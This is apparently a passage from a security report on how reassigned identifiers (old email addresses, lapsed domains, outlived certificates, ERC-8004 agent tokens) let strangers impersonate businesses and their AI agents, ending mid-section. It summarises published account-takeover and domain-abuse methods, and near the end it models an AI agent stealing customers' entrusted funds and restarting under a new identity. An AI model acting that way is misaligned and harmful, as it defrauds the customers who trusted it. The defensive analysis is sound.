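An attack on old email addresses has three phases. In the collection phase, the attacker gathers addresses from leaked databases and checks which are free to register. In the impersonation phase, the attacker registers one of them. In the exploitation phase, the attacker waits for mail meant for the previous holder or requests password resets for accounts tied to the address.

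### How many old addresses strangers could take

Gruss and colleagues measured the first phase by assembling 607 million addresses from public leaks and drawing 10,000 at random from each of the ten most common providers. They then queried the providers' sign-up forms, which show whether a name is available. After weighting each provider by its share of the leaked addresses, they found that 33.5% of addresses were available to register. The figure was 77% at Lycos, which closed accounts after 30 days without use, and 2.5% at Yandex, which closed them after two years.

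Some of those addresses probably never had a holder. Gmail did not reissue addresses in 2018 either, yet 11% of the Gmail addresses in the sample were available to register, as were 60% at Rambler, a Russian provider with the same rule. Most likely, people had typed invented or misspelled addresses into websites that didn't check them. Whoever registers such an address can still take over the website account linked to it, but this isn't reassignment because the address had no earlier holder.

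Addresses on older accounts were also more likely to be available to register. A leak from the music site Last.fm included the date each account was opened. About 30% of the addresses on accounts opened before May 2004 were available, compared with 5% for accounts opened between July 2009 and February 2012.

Mail.ru told the researchers that it released addresses only after six years and considered the attack irrelevant. Microsoft said that former users were responsible for updating their old references, and about a year later it stopped reissuing addresses. The researchers estimated that Microsoft's addresses made up about a quarter of the available ones and Yahoo's nearly half. A repeat of the study today would therefore probably find fewer available addresses, and Yahoo's would make up much of the remainder.

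The paper's summary gives a range of 11 to 19% of users affected, but the two figures measure different things. The 11% comes from a paid online survey of 100 people. Sixty said they had an address they no longer used, 36 of them gave the researchers their old addresses, and 11 had at least one that a stranger could register. The researchers did not check whether those addresses still had accounts attached. The 19% comes from 31 people recruited around a university. Six of them had an old address that a stranger could register and that still had live accounts attached. This finding is more serious, but the sample is so small that the 95% interval runs from about 9% to 36%.

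With permission, the researchers then registered those six people's old email addresses and used password resets to get into their accounts. They found names, phone numbers and home addresses for all six and bank details for two, and they could place orders through the Amazon accounts of three. Some participants had deleted their old mailbox or let it expire to protect themselves after a data leak.

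### Signing in without a password

If the new holder of an email address resets an account's password, the old password stops working, which leaves a trace. Single sign-on lets the new holder log in without a reset.

Single sign-on lets a person use one account, often at Google or Microsoft, to sign in to many websites. The company that runs the account is the identity provider. When a visitor clicks "Sign in with Google", the website sends them to Google, which checks who they are and sends back a signed message. The message contains a permanent user ID, which the identity provider never gives to anyone else, and an email address, which may have belonged to someone else before.

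The website then has to match the visitor to one of its own accounts. In a common design that Liu and colleagues examined, it looks first for an account with the same user ID, then for one with the same email address, and creates a new account if it finds neither. Matching by email address helps customers who signed up with a password and later click the Google button, but it also lets anyone who has since acquired the address into the account. The website's own second login check may not help, because the website relies entirely on Google to verify the visitor, and Google has correctly identified the new holder.

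To see how common this was, Liu and colleagues set up Google business email on a domain that nobody had registered before and tested 100 random sites from the 1,000 most popular. In one test they registered with an email address and a password, then signed in through Google with the same address. They got in at 79 sites, which linked the Google identity to the account. In another test the site already had a Google user ID on file. They deleted that Google identity and created a new one with the same address but a different ID. They still got in at 52 sites. Eighty sites failed at least one of the two tests.

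The 52 sites in the second test are more worrying than the 79 in the first, because they had a user ID on file and ignored the mismatch, while the 79 had no user ID to compare. At 41 sites, two people could use the same account: an earlier holder who had changed address but kept the same user ID, and a newcomer who had taken the old address. Liu and colleagues warned the affected sites, and some began working on fixes, so the rates may be lower now.

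Liu and colleagues estimated how often company email addresses pass from one person to another, using the payroll of New York's Metropolitan Transportation Authority and assuming that staff addresses followed common patterns. They calculated that, if addresses consisted of a first name plus last name, new staff hired from 2014 to 2018 could have taken 48% of the addresses of people who left in 2013. That looks too high, since only 12% of the 2018 workforce in the same data shared a full name with a colleague. The estimate may be inflated because many of the supposed newcomers were former employees coming back.

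### Buying a dead company's domain

An outsider can also recreate expired mailboxes by buying the domain they belonged to. Gruss and colleagues registered datingeurope.net, an abandoned domain that appeared in 83,735 leaked email addresses. Within five days, other servers tried to deliver more than a million messages to it, most of them probably spam. The researchers rejected all of them, but a malicious buyer could have read them and requested password resets.

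In January 2025 the security firm Truffle Security publicized the single sign-on version of this attack. As SecurityWeek's *Google OAuth Flaw Leads to Account Takeover When Domain Ownership Changes* explains, someone who buys a failed startup's domain can re-create former employees' email addresses and use them to sign in to the online services the startup used. According to Apostol (2025), in *Google OAuth Vulnerability Exposes Sensitive Data Through Defunct Domain Exploitation*, the buyer does not recover the old mail. But those services may still hold the company's messages, contracts and staff records, and nobody is left to close the accounts.

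Truffle reported the problem to Google on 30 September 2024. Google first treated it as fraud and abuse rather than a login flaw, according to Lifeboat Foundation's *Google OAuth flaw lets attackers gain access to abandoned accounts* (2025). After Truffle's chief executive, Dylan Ayrey, presented the finding at a hacker conference, Google reopened the report and paid a $1,337 reward. Ayrey said Google had promised a fix without giving a date or a method, according to Kaspersky's *Attack on Google OAuth using abandoned domains*. Computing's *Vulnerability in Google’s OAuth System exposes millions to risk* reports that Google acknowledged the issue but placed responsibility on businesses.

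Google is partly right. A website that identified users only by their permanent user ID would keep the domain's buyer out of an old employee's account, but it might still let the buyer into the company's workspace. Some services admit anyone with an address on the company's domain, so they would treat a newcomer with an unfamiliar ID as a new hire. To prevent this, the service would need to know that the domain had a new owner, which the user ID can't show.

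Apple avoids the problem by not letting anyone open a new Apple ID with the main address of a deleted one, even if the domain has a new owner, according to an Apple support page quoted in the forum post *Email address not available for Apple ID*. The rule blocks honest buyers of a domain as well as thieves.

### Tarn's "orders" mailbox

Tarn's invoicing agent has its mailbox at a public provider. If the provider is Yahoo and Tarn forgets the mailbox after retiring the agent, a stranger could register the address a little over a year later, whereas nobody could register a forgotten Gmail address.

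Mailboxes on Tarn's own domain could cause problems even if no stranger is involved. Suppose Tarn sets up business email there and gives a second agent the address "orders". The agent buys parts from wholesalers for one harvest season, opening accounts on their websites with the "Sign in with Google" button. Tarn then retires the agent, and the administrator deletes the mailbox to save the fee. The next spring, Tarn starts a third agent to take orders from customers, and "orders" is the obvious name for its mailbox.

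This is a reassignment, even though Tarn is both the issuer and the principal throughout. The third agent might sign in with Google on a wholesaler's site and end up in the buying agent's account, which has a saved payment card and permission to spend. It could also cause trouble without logging in. A wholesaler might email to ask whether Tarn wants the same delivery as last year, and an agent built to accept orders might well say yes.

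Nobody has stolen anything, but the wholesaler would struggle to tell which agent placed an order. Its records would show the same account and address in both years. They might also show the wrong user ID, since none of the 52 sites that let a new identity into an old account updated the ID on file. If Tarn had given the address to a human bookkeeper instead, the wholesaler could blame the bookkeeper for purchases the first agent had made. Only Tarn's record of who held the mailbox, and when, would settle who placed each order.

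The simplest precaution is for Tarn to disable the mailbox without deleting it, which cost between $1 and $25 a month per mailbox at 2021 prices. If Tarn does delete a mailbox, it should first close every account the agent opened with it, so it needs to keep a list of those accounts while the agent is running. A name like "orders-2026" would also help, because nobody would reuse it for an agent that starts in 2027.

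Some agents instead get an address on their platform's domain, and the platform decides whether another customer can have it later. Before the agent opens its first account, Tarn should ask the platform whether it reassigns addresses.

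## Checking a domain name: lapses, re-registration and old certificates

Whoever registers a lapsed domain can receive mail sent to its old addresses and replace the agent description file, where callers look up the key used to check an agent's signatures.

### From registration to release

A registry keeps the master list of names for each ending, such as .com, and registrars sell the names to the public. For generic endings like .com, .org and .xyz, both must follow the rules of ICANN, the organisation that coordinates domain names worldwide. Country endings such as .uk have their own rules, and some give the holder less time to recover a lapsed name.

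A holder pays for one to ten years of registration. When that term ends, the registry automatically extends the registration by a year. The registrar then has 45 days to see whether the customer will pay, and it gets the fee back if it deletes the name in that time. ICANN's *Expired Domain Deletion Policy* (2004) requires the registrar to cancel an unrenewed name within those 45 days, unless there is a reason not to, such as a lawsuit, a bankruptcy or a disputed bill. The name then goes through two more waiting periods before anyone else can register it.

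Suppose Tarn's domain expires on 1 September and its registrar waits the full 45 days. The period lengths below come from Nominet's *Domain Lifecycle*, which covers the generic domain endings that Nominet serves as registry operator.

| Stage | Length | Tarn's dates | What Tarn can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-renew grace period | Up to 45 days | 1 September to 16 October | Renew through its registrar |
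| Redemption grace period | 30 days | 16 October to 15 November | Get the name back, usually at a higher price |
| Pending delete | 5 days | 15 to 20 November | Nothing |
| Release | | 20 November | Compete with everyone else for the name |

The whole process takes 80 days here, but it can go faster because a registrar may delete a name at any time after it expires. If Tarn's registrar deleted the name at once, a stranger could have it on 6 October. The 2004 policy requires registrars to tell new customers roughly when they delete unrenewed names, so Tarn can find out which date to expect. The technical standard for registry software, Hollenbeck's *Domain Registry Grace Period Mapping for the Extensible Provisioning Protocol (EPP)* (2004), fixes the order of the stages but leaves their lengths to each registry.

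ICANN's *Expired Registration Recovery Policy* requires the registrar to warn the holder about a month before expiry, about a week before, and again within five days afterwards. As a final warning, the registrar must also stop the name from working for at least the last eight days in which the holder can renew it. Tarn's website and mail could run normally for five weeks after the domain expires, until this outage begins on about 8 October.

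The warnings don't help if nobody notices them. *Domain-Z* (Lever, Walls and colleagues, 2016) describes holders whose only contact address is on the expiring domain, so a notice sent during the outage cannot reach them. Infoblox, a security company that tracks domain names, lost one of its own after missing a few emails. The new owner wanted $40,000 for it and now asks for more than $52,000. Infoblox says names for internal use are especially easy to lose, because nobody immediately notices when they stop working. An agent's domain could be lost in the same way if only other agents ever look at it.

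### Sales before release and the race afterwards

Many names never reach the last row of the table, because some registrars auction their customers' expired names before the registry deletes them and transfer the registration to the buyer. Under ICANN's rules, the old holder can still renew until the eight-day outage ends and must still be sent the reminders. If Tarn doesn't renew by then, the buyer has the name, and the registration keeps its original creation date. This is a reassignment, since Tarn abandoned the name and the registrar passed it on, but in the public record it looks like one unbroken registration.

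Drop-catching services compete for the lapsed names that registries release. Customers order a name in advance, the service tries to register it the moment it becomes available, and if several customers ordered it, the service auctions it. Only accredited registrars can send registration requests to a registry, so these services acquire many accreditations to make more attempts. Lauinger, Chaabane and colleagues (2017), in *Game of Registrars*, found that drop-catchers controlled over 75% of accredited registrars and made more than 80% of all attempts to register a name, but accounted for at most 9.5% of the successes. People re-registered 10% of .com names on the day the old registration ended. For .org, over half of the same-day re-registrations happened within one 30-second span.

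Most lapsed names attract no buyer. *Panning for gold.com* (Miramirkhani, Barron and colleagues, 2018) tracked 28 million .com, .net and .org names that dropped over nine months in 2017. In a typical daily list, buyers took about 11% on the first day and another 5% over the next 29 days. But a working company's name is more likely than most to be bought. Among the names that buyers took at once, 10.8% had old pages in the Internet Archive, against 3.2% of those still unsold after two months. Given the sizes of the two groups, roughly 28% of the names with archived pages were bought immediately, compared with 10% overall. Tarn's website has probably left pages in the archive, so 28% is the better estimate of the chance that its name would be bought immediately if it lapsed.

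The buyer probably doesn't want to impersonate Tarn. Miramirkhani and colleagues attributed 69% of the caught names to speculators, who hope to resell them or earn money from advertising, and found ordinary web content on fewer than 11%. A bad history didn't deter buyers, who took names that Google listed as malicious at twice the rate of other names.

### About 50,400 a day

Infoblox counted an average of about 50,400 re-registrations of dropped generic domain names a day in the first half of 2026, or 65,000 when it included the country endings it could observe. The company keeps a record of every domain it has seen, and counts a re-registration when a name it already knows appears with a new creation date. Both figures come from the first article in its three-part series. Several news reports that August repeated one or the other, including *Cybercriminals Spend Nearly $7 Million on Expired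 Domains*.

This method misses names that registrars sell before deletion, because those keep their old creation date, and many country registries publish no creation dates. It probably also includes some holders who let a name drop and then registered it again themselves. Infoblox concluded that the data couldn't show how many of the names went to people who would use them. The figure therefore measures how often names come back into use under a new registration, not how often they go to someone dishonest.

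Re-registered names made up nearly 20% of new generic registrations and 24.5% of new .com registrations. At 65,000 a day, re-registrations would total about 24 million a year. Verisign's *Domain Name Industry Brief Quarterly Report* (2026) lists 401.6 million registered names at the end of June, so there is about one re-registration a year for every 17 names.

Criminals pay well for some expired domains. Tarre (2026) reports in *Cyber criminals spend USD $7 million on expired domains* that Infoblox traced more than 10,000 names to a group it calls Sable Squirrel, which spent over $7 million on them, an average of about $700 each. Their previous owners include a General Electric healthcare initiative, and most of the names now support illegal sports streaming and gambling sites. The group put 24% of its names to use on the day it registered them and 94% within two weeks.

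Another case suggests that an old link can stay dangerous for years. A marketing service had used one domain to deliver content to major media websites. The domain expired after a larger company bought the service, and for years the links on those websites returned nothing, apparently without anyone noticing. In February 2026 a different criminal group registered the domain and began sending the websites' visitors to malware.

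### What broke when old names found new owners

To measure how often someone registers an expired name and then abuses it, Lever and colleagues compared successive copies of the registries' lists of active names and found 179 million generic names that had expired between late 2008 and mid-2015. They then searched for those names in a set of 320,009 names from eight public blacklists and in a set of 6.1 million names that malware had looked up when researchers or security firms ran it in a test environment.

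Lever and colleagues counted only names that had expired before the first sign of abuse, because many criminals abandon their own domains after using them.

| Sign of abuse after expiry | Names | Share of that collection |
|---|---|---|
| On a public blacklist | 27,758 | 8.7% |
| Looked up by malware | 238,279 | 3.9% |

The blacklist figure is the stronger evidence because people had reviewed those lists for harmful behaviour. Lever and colleagues call all of these malicious re-registrations, but they warn that a lookup by malware indicates abuse and doesn't guarantee it. Only 1.4% of the names in the bottom row ever appeared on one of the blacklists. Lever and colleagues took this as a sign that defenders are slow to notice a change of owner, though it could also mean that many of the names were harmless. Together the two rows contain about 264,000 different names, or one in 680 of all the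 names that expired.

They also reported rapid growth, from 784 blacklisted cases between 2009 and 2012 to over 9,000 in 2014 alone. Some of that increase comes from the method. The record of expired names began in late 2008, so in the early years few names had had time to expire, be re-registered by a new owner and be blacklisted.

The case studies in *Domain-Z* are more useful to someone running an identifier scheme, because they show which systems broke:

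- Name servers, which tell the rest of the internet where to find a domain. Benedictine University used several, and the domain of one company that ran some of them expired. An advertising business bought it and answered every query with the address of its own site. Some of the university's web and email traffic went there, but only when a query happened to reach those servers.
- Accounts that control blocks of internet addresses. Hundreds of the contact addresses on file were on expired domains, so a buyer could have asked for a password reset. Spammers had already taken over some address blocks in this way.
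- Browser plugins. Among about 40,000 plugins for the Firefox browser, the researchers found 159 expired domains that anyone could register. Some of the plugins had tens of thousands of users.
- Software downloads. An unofficial site for users of the Linux system Debian moved to a new domain and let the old one lapse. An unknown party registered it while many computers still had it on their list of places to get updates. Debian had to ask users to remove it by hand.

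The Benedictine case shows that backups can hide a lapsed domain. The planned outage during the redemption period should have alerted the name servers' owner and the university, but the remaining servers kept the university online. Similarly, a customer who can reach Tarn's agent by phone, email and website might not notice that the website has gone.

An honest buyer can also be penalized for what an earlier holder did with a domain. In 2013 the makers of the film *Unstoppable* bought a domain to promote it, apparently unaware that an earlier holder had used it for spam. Facebook's automatic filter blocked the links, and the film's producer and fans accused Facebook of censorship. If Tarn's agent gets a domain with a similar past, its invoices could go to the spam folder.

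### Buying 201 forgotten names

Lever and colleagues started from known abuse and traced the domains' histories. A group at Stony Brook University bought expired names and waited to see who visited them. *Domains Do Change Their Spots*, by So, Miramirkhani and colleagues, simulates an attacker with little money who takes only the names that drop-catchers have passed over.

To tell which of the leftover names were still in use, the researchers checked a commercial database that recorded how often computers had looked up each name while it was active. In a preliminary test, names with over a million past lookups drew at least 10,000 more within two weeks of re-registration, so the researchers set their threshold at a million. During one month in August and September 2019, they found 550 such names across five common endings. They discarded 321 as near-copies of other candidates and lost 57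 to other buyers, which left 172. With 29 names from a pilot, they had 201, at a total cost of $1,464.64, or $7.29 each.

Each name got its own server, which answered every web request with an error page and kept a log. From August to the start of December 2019, the servers received 650,737,621 requests from 5,540,379 internet addresses. Much of this traffic came from automated programs that scan every machine they can find. To filter it out, the researchers ran 52 identical servers with no domain name attached. Anyone who contacted one of those could not be looking for a domain, so the researchers treated that address as a bot on every server. They also used other tests, such as hidden links that a person would never click.

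Of the 5.2 million addresses that sent web requests, 50.6% appeared to be looking for the previous owner's service and 43.6% behaved like bots. But nearly all the genuine visitors went to a handful of domains. Over 95% of the domains got more than 95% of their visitors from bots, and only 7%, or about 14, got more than 1% from genuine visitors. One had been used for file sharing and drew requests from 2.5 million addresses. Another had collected statistics on computer labs for a company that claimed over a thousand colleges as customers. Several had been name servers, including two that a security company had used to trap traffic from infected machines.

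The experiment shows what a buyer could do with very little money, but not what buyers usually do. The names were also far from typical, since the researchers chose ones with heavy past traffic, and about a fifth had been gambling sites. A name like Tarn's would probably get few genuine visitors, but for an invoicing agent, even one customer paying the wrong party would do harm.

The most important result for agents is that automated traffic lasted longer than visits from people. Visits to a former sports news site mostly stopped within a month, presumably because readers gave up after seeing the error page. The lab-statistics domain, which other programs contacted automatically, received about as much genuine traffic at the end of the study as at the start, even though every reply was an error. A program keeps calling a stored address until someone changes its settings. An AI agent might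 be able to question repeated failures, but if it fetches description files through ordinary software, that software may keep trying.

### Why a certificate can outlive the registration

When a browser or an agent opens a secure connection to Tarn's domain, the server presents a certificate and proves that it has the matching private key. In the certificate, a certificate authority vouches that the public key belongs to that domain. For the most common kind of certificate, the authority checks only that the applicant controls the domain when the certificate is issued. The certificate stays valid until it expires, unless the authority revokes it first.

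Registries have no system for telling certificate authorities that a name has lapsed or changed owners. If Tarn loses its domain halfway through a certificate's term and someone else registers it, Tarn still has a valid certificate and the private key for that name. Tarn could then impersonate the new owner, the reverse of the abuse that Lever and colleagues studied. This takes more effort because the domain now leads to the new owner's server, so Tarn would also have to divert visitors, for example by planting a false entry in the address records that the visitors' network stores.

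In *Zombies in Alternate Realities*, Thottungal Valapu, Jonker and colleagues (2026) measured how many such certificates exist. Between October 2025 and mid-April 2026 they collected 52.2 million certificates on 23.6 million newly registered domains. Every day they contacted each server at its last known address to see whether it still presented the certificate. They used registration records and daily lookups to work out when each domain's registration had ended.

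They found 675,000 certificates that were still valid after their domain's registration ended. Half stayed valid for at least 75 more days, out of a normal term of 90 days. According to the paper's introduction, servers were still presenting over 192,000 of them months after the registration ended. The detailed results give a slightly different count of 215,000, or 32%, in use for at least 60 days.

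About 33,000 of the certificates were still valid when someone registered the domain again. Servers kept presenting 7,300 of these after the new registration, half of them for 49 days or longer. Certificate authorities revoked only 4.3% of the 675,000 certificates before they expired. For re-registered domains, the rate was 11.6%.

These numbers don't show that anyone used an old certificate to deceive visitors, because a forgotten server can keep presenting one indefinitely. The study also tracked registrations, not owners, so some of the 7,300 may belong to people who dropped a name and registered it again.

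The sample is also a poor match for a company like Tarn because it contains only new names, and a name registered for a year can't expire within a six-month study. Nearly four in five of the domains were gone within 18 days of registration, and 40% within five. A registrar that deletes a name in its first five days gets a refund, and the name skips the redemption period, so it can return to the market quickly. Many of these names probably belonged to people who register names in bulk and discard them, or to abusers whose registrars shut them down. The study also could not detect names that changed owner by sale without a new registration.

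When an established domain lapses, much of its certificate's remaining life passes before anyone else can register the name. Suppose Tarn's server renews a 90-day certificate on 7 October, the day before the outage begins. The certificate is valid until 5 January, more than six weeks after a stranger could register the domain on 20 November. The industry plans to limit certificates to 47 days by 2029. A 47-day certificate issued on 7 October would expire on 23 November, three days after the domain's release. If the domain were sold before release, the overlap would be longer, because the buyer would not have to wait for the redemption period to end.

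Other systems, including some that link domains to blockchain names, check who controls a domain once and set no end date for the result. Thottungal Valapu and colleagues also examined Maven Central, a public store of Java software where publishers who prove control of a domain can release software under a matching name. Of the 31,853 publisher names they studied, 4,842 (15%) relied on a domain whose registration had since ended. Somebody had published new versions under 214 of those names after the domain was re-registered. The researchers had not compared the signing keys, so they couldn't say whether the former holder, the new one or a thief was responsible. An agent registry that checks domains only at sign-up would build up similarly outdated entries.

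### What a caller finds at Tarn's old address

Suppose a customer's purchasing agent has dealt with Tarn's invoicing agent for three years. Before approving a payment, it fetches the description file from Tarn's domain and uses the key in it to check the invoice's signature. From 8 October the file is unavailable, so the purchasing agent records an error and tries again the next day. On 21 November the fetch succeeds because the domain's new owner has set up a server.

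The connection is secure, because the new owner controls the domain and can get a certificate for it within minutes. The description file is in the right format and may be a copy of Tarn's old one from a web archive, with a different key and bank account. An invoice signed with the new key passes the check. The purchasing agent has followed its procedure correctly, but the procedure establishes only that the invoice came from whoever controls the domain today.

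The purchasing agent could catch this if it had saved Tarn's old key and compared it with the new one. But companies also replace keys for good reasons, so the agent would need a way to tell a routine change from a new owner. Browsers once had a feature that let websites tie themselves to particular keys, but its developers abandoned it. One problem, as So and colleagues point out, was that a mismatch didn't show whether the site had made a mistake or was under attack.

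The new owner will more likely be a speculator with a "for sale" page, and the purchasing agent will get another error. But the speculator's server will still record every request, including the address of the file the agent asked for. The Stony Brook researchers combined such requests with old web pages and mentions elsewhere, and could confidently tell what 128 of their 201 domains had been used for. A buyer with no particular plan could learn in the same way that some software still relies on the name to approve payments.

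The change of owner also means that an invoice Tarn's agent signed in August no longer matches the key on the domain, so an investigator who checks it in December may conclude that somebody forged it. The investigator could also blame Tarn for a fraudulent December invoice, since its signature matches the key in the domain's description file, which still carries Tarn's name. A dated copy of the old description file would correct both mistakes.

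Tarn's best protection is to keep paying for the domain, even after it retires the agent. Renewal notices should go to more than one person and to a mailbox on another domain. SIDN's *Used domain names are valuable*, advice from the Dutch .nl registry, suggests checking whether a domain still gets traffic and removing every account and contact that depends on it before giving it up. Tarn could check its server logs for callers that still request the description file and contact the ones it recognises.

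No study shows when it is safe to stop paying for a domain. Some of the Stony Brook domains were as busy after four months as at the start, and the links to the marketing service's domain were still there after years. Tarn can pay for up to ten years at once. This would be especially worthwhile if the company were closing, because nobody would be left to renew the name or warn its customers.

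## Checking a registry token that can be sold with its reputation

Problems with domains usually start when someone stops paying for them. Tarn's registry token needs no renewal, so it doesn't lapse, but Tarn can sell it along with its ratings.

### How ERC-8004 turns an agent into a token

ERC-8004 is a standard for registering AI agents on Ethereum and similar blockchains, which are public ledgers that many computers keep jointly so that nobody can quietly rewrite them. It defines three registries, which are programs that run on the ledger. The Identity Registry gives each agent a number and a token. The Reputation Registry stores customer feedback under that number. The Validation Registry would record independent checks of an agent's work, but *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) found no working copy on the three blockchains it studied.

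Anyone can register an agent by paying a transaction fee. The registry token belongs to whoever controls a particular ledger address. It points to a registration file that gives the agent's name, description and services, much like the description file on Tarn's domain.

Older copies of the standard differ from the registries now running. The first draft, *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025), had no token and listed one only as a possible future direction. A later draft on Ethereum's standards site introduced the token but did not require anything to be cleared when it was sold. That draft also required the agent to sign an authorisation before a customer could rate the agent from 0 to 100. In the current registries, a transfer clears the agent's payment wallet, anyone except the agent's owner or operators can leave feedback, and a rating can be almost any number.

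### What a sale clears and what it leaves

An agent has two addresses on the ledger, according to Quicknode's *ERC-8004 Identity Registry* (2026). The owner address holds the token and can sell it or change the registration file. The agent wallet signs on the agent's behalf and receives its payments.

| Part of the record | After a transfer |
|---|---|
| Agent number | Stays the same |
| Feedback and validation records | Stay under that number |
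| Agent wallet | Empty until the new owner names one |
| Pointer to the registration file | Stays until the new owner changes it |
| Other stored entries, such as a public key | Probably stay, since only the wallet has a clearing rule |

Clearing the wallet stops the seller from signing for an agent it no longer owns and the buyer from inheriting the seller's signing authority. But the buyer can name a new wallet at once, without any customer's approval, as long as that wallet signs its consent. A stranger who bought Tarn's token could keep the name, point the file at a different service and start taking orders under Tarn's ratings.

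The registry's function for averaging an agent's ratings can filter them by reviewer and subject but not by date, so a program that relies on this average can't separate the ratings Tarn earned from those the buyer earned. Someone who reads the whole ledger can, because it dates every rating and transfer. This is an advantage over phone numbers, whose past holders appear only in carriers' private records. However, the ledger shows addresses but not who controls them.

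A transfer on the ledger doesn't always mean a sale. Brickken's *x402 agent transfer ownership* describes a platform that owns its customers' agent tokens by default and transfers them on request. Xiong and colleagues found an account linked to the platform Nookplot that had registered 6,975 agents and transferred 6,909 of them to other addresses. Some explorer sites flag changes of ownership. One RNWY listing shows that an agent has changed owners once and gives it a trust score of 59 out of 95, although the agent has no reviews and its registration file is missing.

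Control of an agent can also change without a transfer of its token. ERC-8217, a related proposal on Ethereum's site, ties an agent to another token, such as a collectible character. Whoever buys that other token controls the agent, but the agent's own ownership record stays the same. The forum thread *Add ERC 8217* describes a binding that goes out of date if the holder moves the agent's token elsewhere. To catch this, a checker compares the agent's current owner with the owner recorded when the binding was made.

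### Payments to the wrong holder of a name

The public ledger helps only if software checks it, as the Ethereum Name Service (ENS) shows. ENS rents out names such as gold.eth, which people can use in place of a long payment address. After a name expires, its holder has 90 days to renew it. Then anyone can register it by paying a surcharge that starts at $100 million and falls to zero over 21 days.

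An expired domain stops working, which may alert its holder, but an expired ENS name keeps pointing to the old holder's address until a new holder changes it. Payments therefore arrive normally until the change, then go to the new holder. Muzammil, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Panning for gold.eth*, tested seven popular wallet apps, and none of them showed a warning that a name had expired.

A study of records for 3.1 million names found 241,283 that a new owner had registered after they expired, about 17% of all expired names. New owners preferred names with a history of payments. The previous holders of the names they took had received $69,980 on average, compared with $21,400 for the holders of a random sample of expired names that nobody else took.

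The ledger records payments between addresses but not whether the sender typed a name, so Muzammil and colleagues had to infer which payments went to the wrong person. They looked for senders who paid a name's old holder only while that person held it, then paid the new holder while the new holder held it, and never paid the old holder again. They found 2,633 such payments, involving 940 names. Some of the senders may have meant to pay the new holder. But the method misses anyone who had never paid the old holder, so the researchers think it undercounts the losses.

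The paper gives inconsistent figures for the money sent by mistake. Its introduction puts the average at $4,700, but its detailed results give $4,700 as the new holders' average profit and $1,877 as the average amount sent by mistake. If $1,877 is the average per payment, which the paper doesn't make clear, the total is about $4.9 million. The paper also reports that 91% of the addresses that re-registered a name made a profit. This probably covers only holders who received suspect payments, because the researchers found such payments for fewer than one in 250 re-registered names.

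An ERC-8004 token changes hands by sale rather than reassignment, but it creates the same problem for payers as these names did. In every case, a public ledger recorded the change of holder, and the payers' software didn't show it.

### What the ratings are worth today

Xiong and colleagues collected every registration and rating on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base from the registries' launches in late January and early February 2026 to 13 May.

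| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Median cost of leaving one rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |
| Reviewers suspected of being fake | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left without the suspects | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

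Most of the 173,473 registrations are placeholders. On Ethereum, 53% don't point to any file. The same stock description of a trading agent appears in 49,187 registrations, nearly all on BNB Smart Chain. According to the paper's abstract, the agents in the table's second row have a "live" service, but the researchers counted the services listed in the files without checking whether they worked. The share of working agents is probably lower.

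A rating costs so little because the registry doesn't require proof that the reviewer dealt with the agent. The registry bars only an agent's owner and operators from rating the agent, and an owner can get around this by opening a new wallet. Because the registry's summary is a plain average, one extreme rating can move it to any value. If an agent has n ratings averaging m, one more rating of (n + 1)t − nm brings the average to t. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, so a single rating of about −155,000 would bring its average down to zero. Even if ratings were capped at 100, the median agent on each chain would need only one more perfect score to raise its average above 90.

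To find fake reviewers, the researchers traced which address first funded each reviewer's wallet and flagged wallets that shared a source. A shared source suggests coordination but doesn't prove it, since unrelated customers of one exchange could also share one. The behaviour of some groups is stronger evidence. On Base, one operator funded 80 wallets that each gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of those wallets never did anything again. At the median cost, those 800 ratings would have come to about $2.

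The study recorded transfers after registration, but it reports mainly on platforms handing out tokens and gives no count of agents sold with their ratings. Fake ratings are so cheap that buyers have little reason to pay for an old identity's score, though its age is harder to fake. Xiong and colleagues recommend tying each rating to a verified payment and making influence cost more when more is at stake. If the registries did this, genuine ratings would become more valuable, and so would tokens that already had them.

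### When cashing in a reputation pays

*Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models an agent that can either stay honest or steal what customers have entrusted to it and start again under a new identity. A good reputation gives the agent more future business to lose but also more to steal.

The model uses these quantities:

- v is the amount of business that customers entrust to the agent in one period, which grows with its reputation, and v₀ is the amount a new identity attracts.
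- f is the agent's fee, as a share of v.
- θ is the share of v that it could steal.
- κ is the cost of starting again.
- β is what a dollar in the next period is worth today.

In the full model, reputation changes with every period and the agent chooses how much effort to put into its work. The condition is simplest if reputation changes so slowly that v stays nearly constant, and if the agent behaves honestly after restarting. Cashing in then pays when

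θv − κ + βfv₀/(1 − β) > fv/(1 − β)

The left side is the stolen money, minus the cost of restarting, plus the value of the new identity's fees. The right side is the present value of all future fees.

In Gatta and colleagues' numerical tests, with amounts converted to dollars, the agent earns a 6% fee, could steal 70%, and discounts the next period by 10%. Restarting costs $500, and a new identity attracts $100 of business per period.

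| Business per period | Stay honest | Cash in and restart |
|---|---|---|
| $3,000 | $1,800 | $1,654 |
| $10,000 | $6,000 | $6,554 |

The less trusted agent stays honest, while the more trusted one gains by stealing. For each dollar of business, theft brings in 70 cents at once, and honest work brings in 60 cents in fees over time. The gain from theft therefore grows with the agent's reputation, and it covers the cost of restarting at about $4,460 of business. If the owner were more patient and valued a dollar in the next period at 95 cents, the future fees would come to $1.20 for each dollar of business, and neither agent would steal.

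The result depends heavily on the $500 cost of restarting. If restarting were free, the less trusted agent would also gain by stealing $2,100 at once instead of earning $1,800. Registering a new ERC-8004 identity costs only a transaction fee, and fake ratings can make it look established for a few dollars more. The example may also understate the temptation to steal, because it assumes a new identity never attracts more than $100 of business. But these numbers only illustrate the model. Gatta and colleagues haven't yet fitted it to real agents, and the typical paid agent on Base had received only $0.70 by May 2026.

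One remedy is a stake, a deposit that the agent forfeits if it steals. A stake of 10% of the agent's business, with a holding cost of 3% of the stake per period, would keep even the $10,000 agent honest, because honesty would be worth $5,700 to it and stealing $5,551. But Gatta and colleagues also found that a larger stake reduces the effort an honest agent puts into its work, since the holding cost makes extra business less profitable.

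### When the owner can sell instead

Gatta and colleagues don't include sales in their model. The calculation that follows extends it and doesn't come from their paper.

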